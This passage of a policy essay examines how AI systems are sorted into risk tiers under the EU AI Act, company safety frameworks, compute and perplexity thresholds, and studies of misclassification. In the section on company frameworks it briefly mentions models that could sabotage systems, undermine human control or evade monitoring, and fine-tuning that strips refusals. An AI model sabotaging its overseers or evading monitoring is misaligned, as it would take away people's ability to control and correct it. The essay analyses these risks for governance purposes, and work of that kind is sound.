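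Suppose the company rules out recruitment, medical advice and every other high-risk use in its terms, manual and advertising. The assistant is then no longer in the high-risk tier, and only the transparency duties still apply. If a retailer uses it to rank job applicants anyway, the retailer becomes the provider under Article 25. The retailer then has to document and test a system it did not build, and the company does not have to help, because it has specified that the assistant is not to become high-risk. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It is unclear how that requirement fits with the company's exemption from helping.

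In a third version, the terms exclude recruitment, but an advertisement shows a manager using the assistant to sort CVs. The exclusion therefore has no effect, and the assistant is high-risk again.

Paragraph 12 is a form of the maximum rule. It is workable because the Act lists the uses that count, and a stray question about paracetamol is not one of them. But the rule depends on what the provider has written, and actual use may be quite different. In the invented example, the three uses cause 29,098 units of expected harm a year. The exclusions take the assistant out of the high-risk tier whether or not customers respect them. If every customer does, only the 98 units from drafting remain and the lower tier is right. If customers ignore them, all 29,098 units remain. Without exclusions, the assistant would be high-risk even if nobody used it to rank applicants.

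Under Article 25, the duties pass to the retailer, who knows more about the applicants and about whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. This is reasonable for a large retailer with a legal department, but much less so for a shop manager who pastes 40 CVs into a chat window and doesn't know the article exists.

The ninth ban shows that the EU can treat versatile systems differently. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce the banned images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. An image generator with working safeguards can therefore stay on the market. Paragraph 12 has no such test, so a provider could use careful wording to take an assistant out of the high-risk tier even if it still ranks any CVs that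 a user uploads.

A company that wants a reliable answer can go back to selling three products, each with its own documents and tier. The original defence of the Act then holds again, but customers lose the convenience of one assistant, which is much of why people buy general-purpose systems.

### Responses to the draft

The DIHK objects that paragraph 12 makes it hard to tell an intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose. The objection is partly right. If a provider offers help with any task, then on any ordinary reading that includes ranking job applicants, and the Commission can treat this use as intended without relying on misuse. But the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses could also cover a provider that described its product honestly and did not mention recruitment.

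The DIHK also notes that uses evolve and nobody can define them all in advance. It asks for sample wording, a checklist and a template for self-assessment. It also wants companies that document a system's purpose in good faith to be able to rely on their own classification, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. Article 80 of the Act already comes close to this by providing for fines when a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

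The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, wants the high-risk rules read more strictly in several places. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group argues that a system which materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the four conditions. It also criticises examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight take a system out of the tier, because people may rely too heavily on the software's recommendations. The DIHK, by contrast, argues that decision-support tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk, and that a system's degree of autonomy should affect its classification.

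CDT Europe has the better argument about ranking tools. A recruiter who gets a ranked list of 300 applicants may read only the first 20 applications, so human oversight does little for the other 280.

The DIHK is more persuasive about chains of small agents. Under the draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The DIHK warns that if the combination amounts to profiling, every part may become high-risk, including an agent that only moves files between folders. The maximum rule would then also apply to the parts of a workflow.

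CDT Europe also opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, from the list of high-risk uses. Such an exclusion would weaken the claim that the Act labels purposes and not technologies. A bank that scores borrowers with logistic regression has the same purpose as one that uses a neural network, and the same power to refuse a loan, but only the neural network would be classed as high-risk.

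CDT Europe wants the guidance to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that question.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not adopted final classification guidelines, and the latest version was the May draft. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, as Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes, so even the draft was more than three months late. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

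The guidelines will not be binding, but they will probably matter a great deal in practice. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

### Closed lists

The legal scholar Martin Ebers makes a more basic criticism, which better guidelines would only partly address. He argues that the Act's categories are closed and defined in advance. The legislator decided which uses are typically dangerous, and a provider checks whether its system is meant for one of them. Nobody has to assess the system's risk in its actual setting before it gets a tier.

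Ebers thinks this puts some systems in too high a tier and others in too low a one. Software that detects duplicate records or improves someone's wording can fall under a listed use although it endangers nobody, and its provider then has to show that an exception applies. The DIHK similarly complains that companies meet the high-risk label first and the exemption only afterwards. Conversely, health software that falls just outside medical device law may face few requirements under the Act even if its bad advice could injure a patient. Ebers adds that the Act requires a risk management system only for systems already in the high-risk tier. The Act therefore doesn't require a provider in a lower tier to carry out the assessment that might show the tier is wrong.

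He also finds little evidence behind the lists. The Act sets out criteria for adding new high-risk uses, but no official document explains how lawmakers applied such criteria to the uses originally listed. He regards the lists as a political compromise.

The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add, change or remove uses, or amend the four conditions, without a new law. Ebers himself thinks these powers could bring the Act closer to risk-based regulation. So far the list has not changed, and the 2026 amendment left both Annex III and the four conditions as they were.

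A list still lets a firm look up its duties before it starts designing a system, which would be harder if someone had to judge each scenario separately. Paragraph 12 weakens this advantage for general-purpose systems because their tier depends on how an authority interprets marketing and contracts as a whole, so their providers could face a list's rigidity without much of its certainty.

### What applies, and when

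No provider has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet. The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, days before the duties for listed uses were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025.

| Product | Basis for its duties | Start date |
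|---|---|---|
| Slogan writer | Article 50, transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Ranking tool | Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Dose adviser | Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's duties apply last to the most dangerous of the three products, although medical device law already covers it. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking the output.

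The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. This weakens the argument that tiers give legal certainty, at least for now, because a provider may know that its system is high-risk without knowing what will count as compliance.

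A system's duties also depend on its launch date. If a provider puts a ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties do not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. So two identical ranking tools launched a week apart could have different duties, despite having the same tier and risk. The exemption may not last long, since developers tend to redesign AI products often.

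For machinery, the amendment separated the tier from most of its usual duties. An AI safety component in an industrial machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. It must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act. The high-risk label will therefore lead to different requirements for different products. This is a reasonable way to account for context, but manufacturers can learn less from the label alone.

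### One chatbot under several regimes

EU law can apply several labels to one product, as it does with ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. It was the first AI chatbot to get such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the designation as the DSA's most stringent tier of obligations.

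The designation depends on the number of users, which is not a factor in the AI Act's high-risk test. A chatbot with 44 million users would fall below the threshold even if they all asked it about drug doses. But the duties that follow depend more on use than the designation does. OpenAI must assess the systemic risks that arise from how ChatGPT works and how people use it, take measures against them and submit to audits.

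The AI Act also applies. It sets separate duties for the models behind ChatGPT, and some of these duties depend on how much computing power was used in training. Article 50 sets transparency duties for the chatbot. Under paragraph 12, whether the chatbot is also high-risk would depend on whether OpenAI's documents consistently exclude high-risk uses. A retailer that uses it to rank applicants may become a provider under Article 25.

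To avoid conflicts between these regimes, the 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. The DSA's risk assessments and audits are the starting point for these systems, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

Together these regimes cover more than one tier could. ChatGPT's reach, its underlying models and its conversations with the public each have their own rules, so a mistake in one label need not leave the whole product unregulated. But having several regimes adds complexity, and supervisors can still miss a particular use. The AI Office supervises OpenAI but not an unrelated hospital whose nurses ask ChatGPT about doses. National authorities supervise the hospital, but they may not know that its nurses use ChatGPT this way.

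## Labels on the model itself

Some schemes label a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The model behind the slogan writer, the ranking tool and the dose adviser can carry its own label under the AI Act, which is the same in all three products. AI companies apply similar labels in their safety policies. Most of these labels depend on what a model can do or how much computation went into it, not on who uses it or for what.

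### The EU's compute threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a category of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) to train it.

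A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over it.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of business users in the EU and the tools a model has access to, so context has a small effect on the label. Providers of models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report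 serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Any duties on systems built with the model are separate.

Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It was also a fair proxy for capability when the Act was drafted. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, the first stage of training, then used 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training on synthetic data and teaching models to reason, and Epoch AI criticizes rules for often leaving these out. This criticism applies only partly to the EU, since Recital 111 of the Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total.

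Neither the recital nor the threshold counts the computation a model uses after release. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several jurisdictions were based on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at inference time, where a model does more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The timing is consistent with Caputo's warning but doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration.

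### Capability levels in company policies

Company frameworks try to measure dangerous abilities directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, then test for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

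Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses the one for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons is higher, because a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

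In both cases Anthropic plans to use filters that block dangerous requests and answers, pay people to find ways around the filters, and protect the model's weights. It separately recommends that any developer at these thresholds make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, whether through its products or through stolen weights. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these wider recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy was stricter and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

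The policy's other two thresholds depend on more than the model. One covers systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, but it applies only if people rely heavily on them and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. The same weights could therefore meet the threshold at an AI company but not at an advertising agency. Anthropic accurately labels the column of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold".

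The last threshold covers automated research. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or growth of about 81-fold.

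In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold, although its newest released model had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The threshold by then described a company's research programme, so nobody could determine from a single model's weights whether it had been met.

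The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

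The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and the risk that a model undermines human control. A model that reaches a level gets stronger security for its weights, a review of its safety case before release, or both, depending on the danger.

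All three companies therefore rate each danger separately, which gives each model a profile of ratings. A model can be High in biology and below High in cybersecurity. This improves on a single tier because some of the duties can be equally specific. A filter for questions about pathogens, for example, hardly affects an advertising agency that uses the model to write slogans. Securing the weights can't be divided by danger, because a thief who copies a model gets all its abilities. Here the maximum rule again applies, and it makes sense, because the danger that requires the most security has to set the level for the whole model.

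The thresholds in these profiles are less stable than a number like 10²⁵. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July version requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but also requires the model to substitute for a rare expert. A model could therefore cross the threshold between February and July without any change to its weights. Anthropic (2026) also admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders then need to know which version a label refers to.

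### Why label a model at all

The best reason to label a model is that some dangerous abilities carry over into every product built on it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen has that ability whether a company sells it as a tutor, a coding tool or a slogan writer. The provider can add filters, but each new product gives users another chance to get past them. Checking the model once is cheaper than asking hundreds of small firms to test for an unwanted ability that few of them could recognise.

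The reason is even stronger for weights that leave the developer's control. A company can close a customer's account or change a filter on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or that a foreign intelligence service has stolen. Anyone who has the file can remove the safeguards and choose a new use, so the provider's stated purpose no longer limits how the model is used. Anthropic's weapon thresholds therefore cover theft of the weights as well as misuse of its products.

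This argument works for catastrophic harms that depend mainly on a rare ability, but it is much weaker for recruitment. Almost any language model can put 300 applicants in some order, and whether that harms anyone depends on what the retailer does with the list. A capability threshold high enough to single out the models that could help build a weapon would be no help in judging the risk to the retailer's applicants.

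### What changes while the weights stay the same

Capability levels are usually meant to trigger safeguards, so they cannot show how much risk remains once those safeguards are in place. A model rated High in biology with good filters may be safer than a model just below that threshold with no filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether anyone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in saying so, but the point holds for any developer.

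A model's risk also depends on who has access to it. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, so a vetted biologist and an anonymous customer can get different answers from the same model. Employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, which is why, under the policy, developers should consider malicious insiders once models can automate research.

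Tools and permissions also affect risk, as they did for the agent that went from drafting supplier emails to approving invoices. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI gave its High label in biology to ChatGPT agent. That product combined a model with a browser and other tools, so the label was already partly about a system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also distinguishes between settings. It considers catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment less likely in customers' use than in use inside the company.

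Test results depend partly on how much computation testers allow per question. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, a determined user may try a hundred times, and a risk level based on one attempt would then be too low.

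Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, can add a skill or stop the model from refusing requests. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Training a model to stop refusing can take a tiny fraction of this, so the change that matters most for misuse may fall far below the threshold.

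### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic argued in late 2026 about whether one number could mark when development should slow down. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training better predictors as the main source of progress in AI.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Across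 these three models, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they meet a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

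An advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train equally good models with half the computation, a compute threshold will allow models that previously would have required twice the permitted compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity for roughly this reason but isn't sure it is the right metric.

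Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a company can change the number through its training setup or the format of the test, and a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

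The figures support the complaint about missing gains. The index in the last column is Anthropic's internal measure of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Specific abilities are even harder to predict from a model's loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* notes that researchers understand well how pretraining performance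 improves with scale but struggle to predict results on particular tasks.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over, and there is good reason to doubt it, because none of these developers faced a limit, and one that did would probably move staff and computing power into later training.

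A company could game a perplexity limit by making its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to any text containing a Z, so −ln p and perplexity are infinite on that text, however capable the model is otherwise. That trick would be easy to spot, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens or train for a slightly different objective, and it might be unclear whether this was cheating. Comparisons are difficult even between honest companies. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that each company tests on its own private code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's perplexity figures are not on the same scale.

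Larsen and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, still supports a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think auditors could catch egregious gaming, that a shared test set would be fairly easy to build, and that an incomplete limit is better than none. They worry more about "overhang", in which companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held and could advance very quickly once it ended.

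The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining and comparison between companies as problems, and had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity alone, but neither company proposes that.

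A label on the model itself leaves out the context of use, but this is a smaller defect than it would be in a product tier. Both companies worry about AI that improves AI without human oversight, which could happen inside a laboratory before the model has any customers. The same label would be useless for deciding what a hospital must do before it lets nurses ask the model about doses.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

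Acting on a model affects all its uses at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

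For 19 days, customers lost access to the models regardless of what they had been using them for. An agency drafting slogans would have lost access along with anyone attempting a cyberattack. A hospital that had built a dose check on one of the models would have needed a replacement immediately, and a hurried switch to an untested model also puts patients at risk. Cutting off every use spared the government from having to find the dangerous ones, which neither it nor Anthropic may have been able to list.

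Such an order works only while the developer controls access. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without having the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the Commerce Department could have stopped the company from distributing them further, but copies already downloaded would have kept running. A label on an open-weight model therefore has to be right before release, when the least is known about how people will use it.

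## How often AI systems are put in the wrong tier

Measuring how often AI systems are put in the wrong tier requires an independent way to determine the right one. This could be the law, a panel of experts or measured harm, and these can lead to different tiers. For example, if an assistant's terms rule out recruitment, a low tier is correct under the EU AI Act, even if retailers use it to rank applicants anyway and cause harm that would justify a higher tier.

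Each standard for checking a classification has its own problem. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there are no enforcement decisions under them. Experts often disagree. Data on measured harm would be the best test of whether tiers follow risk, but they are the hardest to get. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the EU can add a new use to the high-risk list only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there, and that the EU still has no official method for making that comparison.

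Most studies therefore measure something easier, such as how many systems land in each tier or how often people agree. Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy, because people can agree on a rating that experts consider wrong. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes a survey experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in which participants classified AI systems. One system predicts interactions between drugs. Of the participants who rated its autonomy on a four-step scale, 76% chose "medium", while the experts chose "low".

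### How many systems are high-risk

The share of systems in the high-risk tier can show whether legislators knew what they were regulating, though it isn't an error rate. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged this in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. Voss cited the estimate as 10%, called the draft's definition of high-risk systems expansive and asked Parliament's own staff for a substitute assessment.

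The first detailed count came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it tried to classify 106 systems from a public library of business applications under the drafts of the Act. It put 19 (18%) in the high-risk tier and 44 (42%) in the low-risk tier, thought one might be banned, and could not classify the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were high-risk.

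The results varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In those departments, a tool's purpose almost determines its tier, which supports the case for tiers. But in accounting and finance, the tier was unclear for seven of ten systems.

appliedAI published its count during the negotiations in order to press for clearer criteria, so it had a reason to look for unclear cases. It also reported that, in its discussions with European institutions, most of the 42 looked as though they could fall into the lower tier. If so, the true share was much closer to 18% than to 58%.

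In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) classified AI products and projects from an existing German database under the Commission's original draft of the Act, with help from computer scientists and lawyers. They found that the Act would regulate about 30% of them and that the rest would be low-risk. "Regulated" is a broader category than "high-risk", because some regulated systems have only transparency duties. The database was also not a representative sample.

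The largest count since the Act became law comes from *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of 628 German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute used a language model with web search to collect descriptions of 2,451 uses from the startups' websites and product materials. Five language models then voted on the tier of each use, and human reviewers checked the results. The institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use, applying the maximum rule to whole companies.

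It could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None offered a banned system. If all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, the high-risk share would rise to 34%, and if none were, it would fall to 23%.

### Why 25% does not refute 5–15%

The institute concluded that the share of high-risk startups is significantly higher than the Commission assumed. However, the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest application, which makes a company with several products more likely to count as high-risk.

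The startups had about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the chance that a startup had at least one high-risk use would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. The institute's result is therefore compatible with 7% of applications being high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. Under the same assumptions, if 5% to 15% of applications were high-risk, the Commission's full range, roughly 19% to 48% of startups would have at least one high-risk use.

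Real products are not independent in this way. A company that sells one recruitment tool probably sells others, so its uses will tend to share a tier. If every startup had the same number of uses, all in the same tier, the share of applications would also be 25.4%. At the other extreme, if each of the 142 high-risk startups had just one high-risk use, the share would be about 6% (142 ÷ 2,451). The published totals aren't enough to work out where the actual share lies between those two figures.

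The institute's count also differs from the Commission's forecast in other ways. Its sample consists of startups that build their business on AI, many of them in health care or transport, so it is not typical of all AI applications. The Commission was forecasting the effect of a draft that lawmakers later changed. The institute also did not consider the Act's four exceptions for listed uses, so its count is probably somewhat too high.

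As a count of companies, the 25.4% is still useful to a regulator that wants to know how many will need help, because a startup has to comply if even one of its products is high-risk. Checking whether the Commission's forecast was wrong would require counting applications instead.

Of the 111 startups that build products with generative AI, a general-purpose technology, 14 (13%) were classified as high-risk, compared with 29% of the rest. Companies may mostly use generative AI for less sensitive work. A website that promises help with any task may also give a reviewer too little detail to match against a list of sensitive uses.

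### Tests of accuracy

Four studies report how often labels matched a reference standard: Aiken's survey, the institute's count, a benchmark by Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, 2026), and a database of AI incidents by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (*RiskNet*, 2026).

| Study | Who assigned the labels | Reference standard | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken | 361 online workers | Expert labels for autonomy, impact and other features | 51% |
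| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Five language models, by vote | Reviewers who checked the models' labels | 89.6% |
| Davvetas and colleagues | A small language model with access to the Act | The tier each invented scenario was written to fit | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language models in five set-ups | Experts who corrected a model's first labels | 50–54% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks and standards differ so much. None of them measures whether a system's tier matched the harm it later caused.

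The CSET experiment is the only one of the four that tested people. Its participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read short descriptions of real systems and classified them with one of four frameworks. Three of the frameworks included a rating of "high", "medium" or "low" impact, which is close to a risk tier, though none was a legal tier scheme. With the best framework, participants matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings, or 60% overall.

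How a framework was presented made a large difference. Participants who used one framework without a summary table matched the experts on only 43% of labels. The best framework replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", which describe what a system does without a person. The questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* also included instructions for some participants to consider errors and unintended consequences, and to rate impact by the greater of the possible consequences. Some disagreement about tiers may therefore come from badly written instructions, which are easy to fix.

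Aiken regards accuracy as the weaker measure in the experiment, because the experts disagreed and had incomplete information about the systems. Accuracy also depends on which labels are treated as correct. The experts said a credit-scoring system did not perform a critical activity, while many participants thought it did. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. "High-risk" and "critical activity" are not identical categories, but those participants' judgment was closer to the EU's than the experts' was.

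More detailed frameworks can lead people to give up, which an accuracy score can miss. Interim results from a related survey by the OECD (2022) compared a detailed framework with simpler alternatives. Of the incomplete responses, 48% came from people who gave up after reading the detailed framework, against 10% after reading the others. Accuracy measured only among people who finish therefore reflects the most patient participants.

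The institute's reviewers did not label the startups independently, so its much better figure of 89.6% may overstate the models' accuracy. The reviewers saw each label with the models' reasons for it, then accepted or changed it. People tend to accept an answer they are shown more often than they would reach it on their own. The reviewers found no high-risk startups that the models had missed, which may mean that the models missed none or that the reviewers overlooked some.

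Of the 58 mistakes the reviewers found, 57 put a startup in too high a tier. In 49 of these, the models had labelled a low-risk startup high-risk. Without human review, the institute would have counted 197 high-risk startups instead of 142, or 35% of the total.

Davvetas and colleagues found a similar tendency with a different method. They had one language model write 339 scenarios, each meant to fit one of the Act's four risk levels. A smaller model, given the most relevant articles of the Act, then classified each scenario. It correctly labelled 89% of the banned systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, and it used the "limited" label far too often. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a tier's cases that a model finds with the share of its labels for that tier that are correct, fell from 0.87 for banned systems to 0.45 for minimal-risk ones.

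The labels used as the standard in this test are uncertain, and the researchers say that legal experts still need to validate them. The researchers also based the limited-risk level partly on Article 10 of the Act, although that article's duties concern high-risk systems. Because a model wrote each scenario to fit a tier, the benchmark probably has fewer borderline cases than a real company's product list. The result shows that one small model had trouble recognising when no rule applies, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the best current models could do.

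Better tools can help people as well. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) turned the Act into a sequence of questions and reported that this made people without legal training faster and more accurate. In a similar test in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, 16 people classified systems first with the text of the Act alone and then with a decision tree. That is too few people for a reliable error rate, and some of the improvement with the tree may have come from practice in the first round. Both tests also used the Act before it was final. Still, they suggest that some errors occur because the law is hard to read.

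### When organisations classify themselves

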